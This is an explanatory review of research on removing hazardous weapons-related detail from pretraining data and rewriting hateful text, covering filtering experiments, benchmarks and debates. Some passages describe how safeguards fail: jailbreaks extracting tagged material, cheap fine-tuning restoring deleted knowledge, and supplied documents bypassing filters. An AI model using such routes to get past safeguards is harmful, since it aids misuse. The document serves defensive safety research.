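# Deleting hazardous technical detail and rewriting the harmful text around it in pretraining data

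## What does a pipeline that deletes some harmful text and rewrites the rest do?

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers gather most of that corpus from the web, which contains two kinds of harmful text. A small amount explains, in technical detail, how to do something that could kill a great many people. Far more of it is hateful, violent or cruel but doesn't explain how to do anything. The hybrid pipeline would delete the technical detail before training and rewrite the harmful text around it, adding context and explanation. Researchers have built and tested deletion and rewriting separately, but the combined pipeline is still mostly an idea.

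### What a model takes from web text

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An optimization program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its developers don't want it to produce. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that this objective treats all data as equally good, and that harmful content grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers usually combine curated and uncurated online sources, then apply rules of thumb to reduce harmful, private or copyrighted material.

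A model can acquire both knowledge and propensities from the text that remains. Knowledge means facts and procedures that the model can state or use, and propensities are tendencies to behave in a certain way, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A text can easily teach one without much of the other. A thread of racist jokes contains almost no knowledge, but training on it gives a model thousands of words of practice at writing racist jokes. The methods section of a journal article may contain no ill will and still supply a step that an attacker lacked.

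The case for treating hazardous technical detail differently from the harmful text around it comes largely from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which proposes an explanation for conflicting experimental results. Its models, pretrained without text on dual-use biology (biology that serves medicine and weapons alike), still had little knowledge of it after long retraining. Other groups had found that models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes it. They suspect that propensities don't depend on precise knowledge, and that a model may even need some exposure to harmful behavior to resist it. They present this as a hypothesis, and they studied only biology, in models of modest size.

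Developers could in principle leave the corpus unfiltered and remove harmful knowledge from the finished model, using methods known as unlearning. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can rapidly restore what unlearning suppressed. Filtering the corpus resists this better, according to *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), and the difference matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

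### Keep, rewrite or delete

For any given passage the pipeline has three choices. It can keep the passage as it stands, which is right for nearly everything, including ordinary science and sober reporting of violence. It can delete the passage. Filtering is the general name for this: removing text from the training data before the model sees it. Or it can rewrite the passage so that the new version explains, frames or condemns what the original expressed, which goes by the name of recontextualization. (The same word also names an unrelated method in reinforcement learning, which changes the instructions attached to a model's own answers and leaves the pretraining text alone.)

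The pipeline deletes passages whose technical detail would help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. It rewrites or keeps harmful text that lacks this kind of detail, including hateful attitudes, violent narratives and general discussion.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rewrite. The original is a web page showing a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption, a category label and an empty comment box. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynchings were and connects them to racism. Maini and colleagues wrote their prompts so that the rewriting model would preserve essential factual information while adding ethical context. That suits the postcard but not a passage on weapons, because the rewrite would keep any instructions for making them.

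Deletion can also remove knowledge a model should have. Anwar and colleagues observe that training data contains historical facts, such as genocides and slavery, that developers cannot simply discard. A model that had never read about a massacre would be ignorant of it and not obviously safer.

Besides these three treatments, hazardous sentences can be left in place with a special marker before each one, as in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026). Later training pairs hazardous questions with answers that start with the marker, and pairs some of the same questions with refusals when the marker is absent. Marking has a drawback for mass-casualty detail because the model still learns the material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, warn that with tagging methods in general, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safety training) may draw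 such material out. Developers can also add text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, at about 1 percent of the training tokens, reduced misaligned behavior far more than removing negative discussion of AI did.

### One document, from the web to the training run

An invented example is a forty-paragraph magazine feature published on the anniversary of a notorious attack. Most of it covers survivors' memories, the police investigation and the trial. Several paragraphs quote the attackers' pamphlet, which is full of hatred for the people they killed. One paragraph, drawn from a court exhibit, describes in technical detail how they prepared. Below the article, a few readers have left comments praising the attackers.

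A crawler copies the page, and a cleaning program strips out menus and advertisements and discards duplicate copies. The text then reaches the first classifier tier. A classifier is a program that sorts text, usually by scoring it for some property. A tier is one stage in a sequence of classifiers, where stages that use little compute pass doubtful text to more careful ones. The first tier may be just a list of words. O'Brien and colleagues used such a list, and about 92 percent of their pretraining documents passed it with no further inspection. The feature contains several of the listed words, so it goes to the next tier.

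A more careful classifier now scores each passage of the feature for technical detail that would help an attacker and, separately, for harmful attitudes. The pipeline takes an action such as deletion when a score is above the threshold for that action. The court-exhibit paragraph scores above the deletion threshold, so the pipeline deletes it. The pamphlet quotations and the readers' comments score low for technical detail but high for hatred, so the pipeline rewrites them. The survivors' memories describe terrible things but score low on both, so the pipeline keeps them word for word.

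The pipeline first deletes the exhibit paragraph, so that the language model doing the rewriting never receives it as input. The model then rewrites the pamphlet passages as an account of what the attackers believed, whom they blamed and why their claims were false. It reduces the comments to a couple of sentences saying that some readers admired the attackers and what such admiration has led to elsewhere. A final check looks for leaks, meaning deleted information that reappears in the rewritten text or that a reader could work out from it. If the paragraph on the trial mentions the same technical detail in passing, the deletion has achieved little.

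The pipeline adds the edited text to the training data. Deletion shrinks the corpus, so developers must add more text to avoid comparing models trained on different amounts. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic filtered a larger initial pool so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples.

A classifier can flag harmless text and miss hazardous text. Precision is the share of flagged text that is truly hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous text that the classifier flags. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus holds a million passages and that 1,000 of them belong to the hazardous core. At a low threshold the classifier flags 2,000 passages, 900 of them hazardous, so its precision is 45 percent and its recall 90 percent. The pipeline then deletes 1,100 harmless passages and misses 100 hazardous ones. At a higher threshold the classifier flags 800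 passages, 700 of them hazardous, which raises precision to 87.5 percent but lowers recall to 70 percent. The pipeline then deletes only 100 harmless passages but misses 300 hazardous ones. In the feature, poor precision might lead the pipeline to delete a survivor's description of her injuries. Poor recall would let the exhibit paragraph through, perhaps to the rewriting model, which is meant to keep the facts and so could preserve the hazardous detail.

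Researchers can tell whether the pipeline worked only after training a model on its output. Testing the model on real weapons knowledge would mean writing that knowledge down, so they test it on less dangerous, related knowledge, called proxy knowledge. They usually use WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark), a public multiple-choice test on biological, chemical and cyber threats. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), a safety assessment of one of Amazon's models, reports that the test has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, each with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A filtered model that scores near 25 percent probably lacks the proxy knowledge, but researchers can only infer that it also lacks the more dangerous knowledge.

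WMDP does not measure propensities, since a model can know a lot of virology without tending to produce harmful text. To measure propensities, Maini and colleagues rewrote existing sets of harmful requests as openings for the model to continue, then counted how often the continuation was unsafe. This format suits a model straight out of pretraining, which completes text and has not yet learned to hold a conversation.

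### Where the two halves come from

Filtering is much older than rewriting. For years most developers have relied on simple rules that drop pages from particular web addresses or pages with explicit profanity, and *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that these rules remove only a small amount of harmful content. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions that automated filters can also suppress legitimate writing in African American English, and Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that filtering disproportionately removes text from and about marginalized groups.

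Filtering for dangerous knowledge is more recent than filtering for bad language. In 2025 Chen and colleagues scored every document in a pretraining corpus for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, deleted those above a threshold and trained models from scratch on the rest. This lowered the models' scores on WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, did something similar for biology at about the same time. Both teams judged whole documents, so they would have deleted the entire magazine feature if it scored too high. Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, and cite earlier findings that unwanted text often sits inside otherwise benign documents. They add that most frontier laboratories now do some basic filtering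 for safety.

A shortage of data motivates rewriting as much as safety does. *Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang et al., 2025) notes that training datasets are growing faster than new text appears on the web. It proposes making unusable data usable by having a model rewrite each example to remove private information or toxic language and leave the rest. Anwar and colleagues' 2024 survey had already included, among more than 200 research questions, whether a language model could edit the harmful aspects out of data so that developers would not have to remove the data itself. The survey warns that any alignment problems in the rewriting model may corrupt the text in unintended ways.

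Maini and colleagues took up the idea the following year, producing about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) locates toxic spans in raw text and rewrites only those, preserving the meaning.

### How far anyone has joined them

No published system from 2025 or 2026 seems to delete hazardous technical detail and rewrite the text around it, though a laboratory could be running one without having said so. The closest public example is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Maini and colleagues. They gave each text a safety score from 0 to 5. They left text scored 0 unchanged, had a model rewrite text scored 1 to 3, and used text scored 4 or 5 as raw material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and for short pieces of moral instruction.

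This sorts text three ways, but along a single scale of harm. The harms covered by the refusal dialogues include harassment and discrimination as well as malware and physical injury, so an abusive rant and a technical manual can end up in the same category. The full recipe also trains the model on unsafe passages with warning tags scattered through them. SafeLM's developers wanted a better-behaved model, and no part of the design is meant to keep a particular body of facts from it.

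*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares filtering with rewriting but does not test them together. The researchers built a small artificial world of compounds and their health effects, then trained one model on a filtered version of its text and another on a rewritten version. Neither method reliably stopped its model from answering harmful questions under attack. The paper also describes SafeLM as the only publicly available safety-pretrained model, which suggests that the field is small.

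Work on cleaning pretraining text already has a way to choose between deletion and rewriting. *UltraX* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model judge whether a page contains anything of value, then return either a deletion notice or a lightly edited version. The pages it deletes are advertisements, clickbait and gibberish. Safety filtering in current models can be much simpler. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that detect, remove or redact content, chiefly sexual material and personal data, and lists detection tailored to individual harms as a plan for future training runs.

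## How well does deletion remove dangerous knowledge, and how much text must go?

The hybrid pipeline works only if deleting a small amount of text changes what the model learns. If a model can work out the deleted detail from the ordinary science left in its training data, the developer must delete far more or rely on other safeguards. Several teams have trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Their filters removed from 0.1 percent to more than 8 percent of the data, and people who have run such experiments disagree about how much text developers need to delete.

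### Five models that differ only in their filters

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model from scratch with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design and the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were used in an annealing phase, with half the text from web pages and the rest from academic writing, encyclopedia articles and instruction data. Models with filtered data were trained on some of the remaining text twice to make up for what was deleted.

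The strong filter deletes any document that contains at least two terms from a list of biological terms. It removed 8.42 percent of the web documents (about 34.5 million) and 9.36 percent of the annealing documents. A milder version passes the flagged documents to a classifier and restores those that appear harmless, which reduced the share of annealing documents removed to 4.96 percent. The researchers set the classifier's threshold at only 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred deleting harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. They also trained an extra-weak variant with the threshold at 0.5, which removed 0.94 percent of the web documents (about 3.9 million) and 2.02 percent of the annealing documents.

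The researchers measured proxy knowledge with WMDP biology questions, leaving out those that other models could answer from the options alone. They asked the questions in two formats, multiple choice and cloze. In the cloze format, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which of the four answers it rates as the most probable continuation. Guessing scores 25 percent in either format. They measured general ability with four standard tests: MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) and HellaSwag (picking the plausible continuation of a scene). The scores below are percentages.

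| Test | No filter | Keywords only, both phases | Keywords only on web text, classifier added in annealing | Classifier added in both phases | Classifier added on web text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 42.97 | 35.37 | 33.99 | 35.25 | 36.75 |
| Proxy knowledge, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 | 26.77 | 25.74 | 25.19 |
| Proxy knowledge, average | 39.66 | 29.90 | 30.38 | 30.50 | 30.97 |
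| MMLU | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 | 43.91 | 43.16 |
| PIQA | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 | 78.35 | 77.20 |
| LAMBADA | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 | 51.81 | 48.86 |
| HellaSwag | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 | 55.41 | 55.67 |
| General ability, average | 56.05 | 55.53 | 57.88 | 57.37 | 56.22 |

On the cloze questions, every filter brought the score to within two points of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 34 to 37 percent. Some of their score above guessing may come from test-taking skill, such as picking up clues from the wording of the options, but the experiment can't separate that skill from leftover biology knowledge. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the filtered models scored lower only because they had seen fewer quizzes. They gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra practice on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points,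 and the gap between them did not change.

Filtering seems to reduce general ability only slightly. Keyword filtering in both phases lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points and the average by half a point. The apparent gains elsewhere come mostly from LAMBADA, where a difference of several points doesn't mean much, because the paper reports the unfiltered model's score as 47.08 in one place and 51.87 in another.

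Adding a classifier to the keyword filter returned documents to the corpus but barely raised proxy knowledge. The average went from 29.90 with the keyword filter alone to 30.50 with the classifier in both phases. Many of the documents that the keyword list deleted had therefore contributed little or nothing to the scores. A developer could evidently delete less than 8 percent without making the filter much less effective, but the table doesn't show at what point effectiveness would start to drop.

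Of all the filters in the study, the extra-weak filter comes closest to removing only a narrow core, so it might have shown how well such narrow deletion works. However, the table that compares the other filters leaves it out. The public model card, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, lists the extra-weak model among the downloads, so anyone with suitable hardware can test it. Even this filter removes more text than the hybrid pipeline would, because its classifier learned to recognize proxy knowledge, which is much more common in ordinary research papers than the hazardous core.

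### What retraining brings back

Deletion would do little to protect a downloadable model if anyone could quickly restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues therefore retrained their models on scientific papers about the proxy topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this retraining better than models protected by any of the post-training safeguards in the comparison. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within several hundred steps. Retraining on unrelated encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' proxy scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic.

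The version of the paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026 adds a test in which the researchers retrained a filtered model on 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had scored as most hazardous. This restored less proxy knowledge than the scientific papers did, so someone who obtained the deleted text would have been no better off than someone using the published literature.

The researchers concede that ten thousand steps is not very many. Anyone who can run a hundred steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting suitable data, and note that the makers of WMDP reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. They add that nobody understands well how the effort of assembling such data relates to how much retraining on it achieves.

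The researchers also tested whether teaching models false biology might work better than only withholding the real information. They had a language model rewrite the proxy papers to contain false biology, then mixed these versions into the annealing data of filtered models. This mostly failed. The false papers slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice questions, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on other measures. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology text made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit clues in the test. For the hybrid pipeline, this is a reason to delete a hazardous passage instead of replacing it with a plausible but incorrect one.

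### Anthropic's 33 percent

Chen and colleagues filtered for a wider set of weapons and saw a smaller effect. Their unfiltered model scored 33.7 percent on WMDP questions and their filtered model 30.8 percent, each give or take 0.4. That is a fall of 2.9 percentage points. The post describes it as a 33 percent reduction, because it counts only the part of each score that lies above guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

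The unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed about a third of that margin. This way of measuring removal is fair, but it makes a small change sound large when the original model knew little.

Anthropic's formula also allows a rough comparison with O'Brien and colleagues. On the full set of public WMDP biology questions, their unfiltered model scored 52.79 percent and their keyword-filtered model scored 39.91 percent, so the filter removed 46 percent of the lead over guessing. The two experiments' results are therefore closer than their raw drops of 12.9 points (O'Brien) and 2.9 points (Anthropic) suggest, although the models, questions and filters all differed.

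Chen and colleagues at Anthropic could adjust how much text their filter removed by changing its threshold. They report that an overly aggressive filter mainly lowers scores on the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, so they compared candidate filters by how much of that score remained for a given fall in the weapons score. With the filter they chose, four of the five measures of useful ability (prose, code, MMLU overall, and chemistry and biology) showed no apparent harm across the thresholds they tried, and the fifth, mathematics, rose and fell without a pattern. Their headline result uses a threshold of 0.939, at which none of the five fell significantly.

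With a threshold that high, the filter deleted only documents about which the classifier was confident. The result therefore suggests that fairly narrow deletion works a little. The post doesn't report what share of the corpus was deleted, so the result is hard to compare with the 0.94 or 8.42 percent in the other study.

One combination of filters left the trained model with a slightly higher weapons score than no filtering at all, even though the classifier it used as a second check on the documents had ranked first in the team's own accuracy tests. The researchers suspect that the test documents, which were written by a language model, didn't resemble real web text.

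### The dispute over breadth

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, has since sounded less hopeful. He explained in a post on X that the company had decided filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. Deleting only very specific material, such as text directly about these weapons, had relatively small effects on what the models could do, and broader filtering gave mixed results. He acknowledged that filtering is appealing because nobody can jailbreak a model into revealing something it never learned, and a thief who steals its weights gains nothing on that topic.

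Wei thought more research could have helped. But he also thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making models much less useful to scientists, and he doubted that the benefit would justify this loss. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen prompts and answers while a model is in use, and it can update them as people discover new jailbreaks. Wei thought filtering might still make sense for other subjects, particularly those with few legitimate uses.

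Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, replied in 2026, speaking for himself, not for the institutions behind the paper. He welcomed the account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their views because of it. He asked how much benign biology knowledge Anthropic's models lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, whether the team used a simple keyword list or several stages, and whether it replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on neighboring subjects. In his own project, he said, adding extra general biology text repaired most of the damage to benign knowledge. He also asked whether the tests resembled textbook quizzes or realistic tasks designed by experts, and whether Anthropic had run all of these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

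O'Brien conceded much of Wei's point. He expects simple filtering to struggle with precise interventions, and said that too little is publicly understood to tell how precise a filter can be. As a counterexample, he cited his own 7-billion-parameter model, whose WMDP score fell close to chance while its scores on school and college biology held up. A model can apparently lose much of its specialist biology knowledge and still keep what a student would know.

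He suggested a way to avoid hindering science. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and offer that version to nearly everyone, then pretrain a copy further on the deleted text and offer it only to registered biologists. This works for a company that controls access to its models, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download. O'Brien regards filtering as most valuable for downloadable models, because they have no outside classifier monitoring their answers.

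Wei's account is the most direct testimony on narrow filtering at a frontier laboratory, and it is evidence against relying on a narrow core. But he gives no numbers, and his most pessimistic claims are predictions, including his estimate of how much science a successful filter would have to remove. He and O'Brien also have different goals. Wei wants a model, probably a large one with access to tools, to be of no real help to someone building a weapon, while O'Brien wants a model without tools to fail questions about proxy knowledge and to keep failing after retraining. A filter could easily meet O'Brien's goal without meeting Wei's.

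O'Brien said that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to measure how filtering changes as models grow, but lacked the computing power. Results of that kind have since come from a related field.

### Filtering protein sequences

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids instead of words. It is trained to fill in hidden parts of these sequences, and it can then help predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Because such models could also help someone design a dangerous virus, some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data with different amounts of viral material removed.

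The study's filters are nested, which makes this the most direct published test of how a filter's breadth changes its effect. The widest removes every viral protein and its close relatives, about 4.8 percent of the database. The narrowest removes only proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.11 percent. In a model with 650 million parameters, the narrow filter raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (a nat is a unit of information, like a bit) and the wide filter raised it by 0.161. Deleting 42 times as many entries increased the error by only about 1.6 times as much. Prediction on non-viral proteins stayed almost the same.

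That looks encouraging for narrow deletion, but much of the effect comes from one family of viruses, which the unfiltered models had learned unusually well. In the 3-billion-parameter model, this family accounted for more than three quarters of the measured drop in predictive ability. The filter barely affected the model's ability to predict mutations in some other families.

Maiwald and colleagues also found little spillover. When they deleted some viral families and kept others, the 650-million-parameter model lost ability mainly on the deleted ones. In this domain, the model did not readily generalize to the deleted families from related ones. A narrow filter can therefore remove the knowledge it targets, but it leaves in whatever the developer forgot to list.

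Filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 3 billion parameters, although one might expect larger models to infer the missing knowledge from everything else they know. Unfiltered models got better at viral proteins with size. Filtered models gained only about 36 percent as much on predicting viral mutations, but kept practically all of the improvement on non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two studies of language models that found the same trend, one of them *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. All of these models are far smaller than frontier systems. The extra benefit of wider filters also grew with model size, so a narrow filter that looks nearly sufficient in a small model may look less so in a large one.

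Retraining the models on the deleted viral families restored almost all of their lost performance. For the largest model, this took an estimated $47 to $79 of rented computing time. The cost rose with model size, so deletion might protect much larger models better. The same researchers estimate that one of the retraining runs against O'Brien and colleagues' language models would cost about $50 if a suitable dataset is already available. That condition matters more for text than for proteins, because most viral sequences are in public databases.

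The study's researchers acknowledge several limits. They trained one model per configuration, used a single architecture, and measured prediction on viral proteins but did not try to estimate risk from those measurements. They also trained for fewer steps than the original developers of this type of model did, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still widening when they stopped.

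*The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about related models. The team tried to recover filtered knowledge by fine-tuning and by probing, which means reading information out of a model's internal state. In some cases they recovered it with minimal effort, and in others filtering had never fully removed it. The second finding does not fit easily with the small spillover in Maiwald and colleagues' models, but a difference in the models or in what the teams tried to predict may explain this.

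### What a search tool puts back

These results all concern what a model remembers, but a model can also use what it reads. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the tested model saw only the question, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract containing the answer. The filtered models had missed the specialist papers in training, but they did well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did.

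Filtering keeps a model from memorizing hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't remove the general reading ability and basic science needed to understand a paper, which a useful model must keep. So a user who pastes in a hazardous document can get help with it, and a model with a web browser may find the document without the user's help.

Adding circuit breaking to filtering closed much of this gap, since models with both defenses resisted answering even when given the abstract. But no model's defenses withstood retraining combined with the open-book test. Someone with a copy of the weights and the right document can therefore get past every defense in the study.

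How much the cap matters depends on the user. The researchers note that a person with a search tool could use it directly, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring for a novice, who may not know what to search for or how to judge the results, because a capable model can help with both. The discussion after Wei's post took his concern about tools further. Even with a perfect filter, if the model can still look everything up, the developer needs some way to stop it from using what it finds, such as refusal training or monitoring. According to this argument, a safeguard good enough to do that would also have stopped the model from using memorized knowledge, so the filter was unnecessary.

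The argument is strongest for a model that runs on its developer's servers with monitoring. It assumes that one safeguard works every time, but developers usually combine several because none is completely reliable. It also fits poorly with downloadable models, whose users can switch monitoring off. O'Brien and colleagues based their case on that situation. They argue that a model that has never learned something is of little use to a misuser, even after a jailbreak has removed every refusal. The ability of filtered models to use information they are given may also be a benefit, because a company could connect a filtered model to a specialist database for trusted users only.

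### Does a narrow core suffice?

The evidence is strongest for wide filters. Keyword lists and low thresholds that delete several percent of a corpus brought scores on the harder test of proxy knowledge close to chance, and scores stayed low through long retraining. The evidence for narrow filters is thinner and mixed. Anthropic's high threshold cut the model's small margin above chance by a third, and Wei reports that narrow deletion did little in practice. The narrowest protein filter, however, had more than half the effect of the widest, mostly because of one family of viruses.

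A narrow filter could fail because it misses copies and fragments of the hazardous text, which would be an engineering problem. It could also fail because a model might assemble the same knowledge from thousands of ordinary papers and textbooks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that early language models sometimes acquired knowledge that seemed to be missing from their training data, which either problem could explain. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter as an unsolved question. It also cites research in which language models inferred general facts from pieces scattered through their training text, and a 2025 test in which one implementation of filtering proved ineffective on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to the *International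 AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviors, but researchers don't yet fully understand how training data gives rise to capabilities.

Whether deleting a narrow core is enough probably depends on the developer's goal. Removing the passages that contain specific technical detail should go a long way toward stopping a model from reciting it, since a model is unlikely to reproduce an exact procedure it never saw. But the knowledge that would let a model help a determined person work the procedure out includes ordinary microbiology and chemistry. Deleting that much would remove the science that Wei wants to keep, and a model with a search tool would regain a good part of it.

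WMDP cannot measure how well deletion removes hazardous detail, because its questions cover the surrounding science. A filter that removed all of the hazardous detail and nothing else would leave most of the tested knowledge in place, so the model's score would barely change and the filter would appear to have failed. A fair test would need questions about the hazardous detail itself, and a laboratory that ran one would have good reason not to publish it.

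## Why rewrite harmful attitudes instead of deleting them?

Rewriting is meant to expose a model to harmful attitudes in pretraining without giving it raw abuse to copy. Deleting hateful and violent text along with the technical detail would be simplest, and it would make the model less likely to imitate that text. But models trained on little toxic text are worse at recognizing it, and several experiments suggest that later safety training has less effect on them.

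### What a model loses along with the toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues scored every document in the C4 web corpus for toxicity, deleted those above a chosen threshold and pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the rest. Heavier filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at identifying toxicity. The models that identified it best were pretrained after the researchers instead deleted the least toxic documents.

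Filtering out toxic text also hurt unrelated skills. Deleting the most toxic 24 percent of the corpus lowered question-answering scores by an average of 2 percent, although deleting only the top 2 percent did no damage. Having less text may explain some of the drop, as Longpre and colleagues point out, but it can't explain all of it, because a filter for low-quality writing removed a similar share of the corpus and raised the average score. Toxicity was also a poor sign of worthless text. Books contained more profanity and sexual content than the other sources but ranked among the best written, so a strict toxicity filter removes novels along with abuse.

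Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, looked at what happens after pretraining, since developers now train most models further before release. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content. The posts made up between 0 and 25 percent of each model's data. Every model got the same amount of C4, so the posts didn't replace any clean text.

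The researchers expected the 4chan posts to help because of how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so it stores several along overlapping directions. In a tiny artificial model, the researchers found that a rarely seen pattern overlapped heavily with others, and that the overlap shrank as examples of it became more common. If toxicity is rare in the training text, then pushing a model away from it may also damage unrelated concepts stored nearby. There was some support for this idea in the larger models, where simple classifiers reading their internal activations detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when a quarter of the training data came from 4chan.

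The researchers then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. The most important was steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity while it generates text. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' continuations of one set of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | 10 percent 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
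| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |

Training on 4chan posts made the model more toxic before treatment but less toxic after every treatment. The benefit varied a lot, and for ordinary fine-tuning it was under two points. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but made the model trained on 4chan posts noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Raising the share of posts above 10 percent made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the model trained only on clean text.

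Training on the posts did not protect the model by itself. An automated search for prompts that would break each model's defenses succeeded 80 percent of the time against the clean model and 82 percent against the model trained on the posts. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the other.

These results are a good argument against deleting all toxic text, but they don't show that rewriting it is a good idea, because the models were trained on unedited 4chan posts. If the benefit came from seeing abusive language itself, a rewrite that describes an insult without repeating it might lose some of that benefit.

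### Building the recipe one ingredient at a time

Maini and colleagues tested what rewriting contributes by pretraining versions of their 1.7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of text. They then gave every version the same instruction training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and fine-tuned each one on grade-school math problems.

Harmless fine-tuning, such as on math, can weaken a model's refusals. Right after safety training, the conventionally pretrained model and the one pretrained with the full recipe looked about equally safe. After fine-tuning on math, the conventional model complied with nearly four times as many harmful requests as before, while the other barely changed. Maini and colleagues therefore waited until after the math fine-tuning to compare the mixtures by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed.

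| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| All the raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only text with a safety score of 0, the safest | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues made from text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | −5.1 points |

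Training on only the safest text produced a less safe model than training on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. Adding the rewritten text made the model safer than the one trained on everything. By their figures, moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than either the rewritten text or the refusal dialogues, though they credit it with the "largest gain." It was added last, so the model that included it had the lowest rate.

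The ablation added each kind of data on top of the previous ones, which limits what it can show. Moral education might have done much more if it had come first, or nothing without the refusals. The researchers also didn't try adding refusal dialogues to the safest text without the rewritten passages. A model trained on enough refusals may not need the rewrites, in which case a developer wouldn't have to produce tens of billions of tokens.

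The model trained on rewritten text did 5.2 points better than the model trained on raw text, but the rewritten data also left out the worst material, scored 4 or 5, entirely. Some of the advantage may come from that omission rather than from the rewriting.

The most important limitation for the hybrid pipeline is that no version deletes only the technical detail. The version trained only on the safest text lost racist rants, violent stories and dangerous instructions together, so the five-point rise can't be traced to any one of them. A direct test would need to compare a model whose training data lacks only the hazardous technical detail with one whose data lacks only the harmful text around it. It would also need to measure knowledge, because a model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer. All the models in the ablation were also tiny by current standards.

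In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Dylan Sam and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. One model received the rewritten text and refusals from the start, others received them after reading only safe text for 20 or 60 percent of training, and one read only safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, the model that read only safe text was again the least safe right after pretraining. Adding the rewritten text and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of training usually gave the safest models, perhaps because a model benefits from learning general language and facts first.

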